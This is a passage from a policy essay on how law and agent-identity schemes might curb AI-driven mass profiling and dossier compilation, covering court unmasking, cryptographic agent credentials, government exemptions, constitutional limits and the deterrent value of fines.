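A court could order a website, hosting company or model provider to disclose its records about an operator. Getting those records takes time and money, and US courts often require evidence of a valid claim before unmasking an anonymous speaker. The records may also lead only to a false name or a company abroad. There would be more companies to question if the operator used several model providers, and no model provider to question if the operator ran the model on their own computer.

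Two recent proposals would give agents identities that others could check. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a unique identifier for each agent, tied to a secret cryptographic key. The agent would sign its actions with the key, and anyone could verify the signature. The agent could also disclose only the details a situation required. Signatures can show that the same key signed two actions, but they identify a person only if someone has reliably linked the key to that person.

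*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry that would provide such a link. Government departments' systems would reject any agent without a valid credential. This could work for filing a tax form, but it would do little against dossiers unless ordinary websites also turned away unregistered visitors, which would end much anonymous reading of the web. Malicious operators could also disguise their agents as human visitors.

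### Would limits on mass profiling work?

Paleka and colleagues argue that because investigations are now cheap, AI without legal limits will give governments and others "unprecedented power" over people's speech and privacy. 爱范儿 also wants the law to address large-scale automated collection and analysis of public information, not just the publication of secrets.

Most existing US laws apply only after someone publishes information, makes a threat or commits some other harmful act, but mass profiling can affect people before then. People who know that an employer or official can easily link their anonymous account to their name may stop posting, even if nobody ever does so. The GDPR already restricts such profiling in principle, so Europe's main problem is enforcement.

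Privacy law is hardest to apply to governments, because they often exempt themselves. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* finds that the UK exempts its intelligence agencies from many rules on AI. The GDPR does not cover national security either. According to Ball's *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), US federal agencies can legally buy bulk data that links anonymous accounts to names. Limits that apply only to private operators would leave these government powers in place.

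A broad American limit on private profiling would also face a constitutional challenge. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing, and suggested that creating and sharing information is speech. A limit would need to leave room for journalists, who sometimes compile files on many people to expose wrongdoing. A rule based only on the number of people profiled could apply to a newspaper investigating 500 officials but not to a stalker investigating one woman.

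As Clearview's fines show, a regulator can fine a foreign company with no local office or assets but may be unable to collect the money. California fined a broker based in Virginia, but that company was in the same country and presumably wanted to keep selling Californians' data. A foreign government that profiles exiled critics has no similar reason to cooperate.

An operator running an open-weight model at home can compile a dossier without an AI company noticing. A fine deters someone who considers only money if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the expected gain. If the expected gain is $300, a $10,000 fine is enough only if that chance is above 3%. The chance may be much lower if the dossier never leaves the operator's computer.

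A business that sells dossiers is easier to find, since it needs customers, a way to take payment and probably some advertising. Legal limits therefore seem most useful against commercial profiling, even if the business uses an open-weight model. Limits on data brokers also work whichever model an agent uses, because the agent can't buy an address that brokers no longer sell. It may still find the address in a relative's old post or in a leaked database whose seller already ignores the law.
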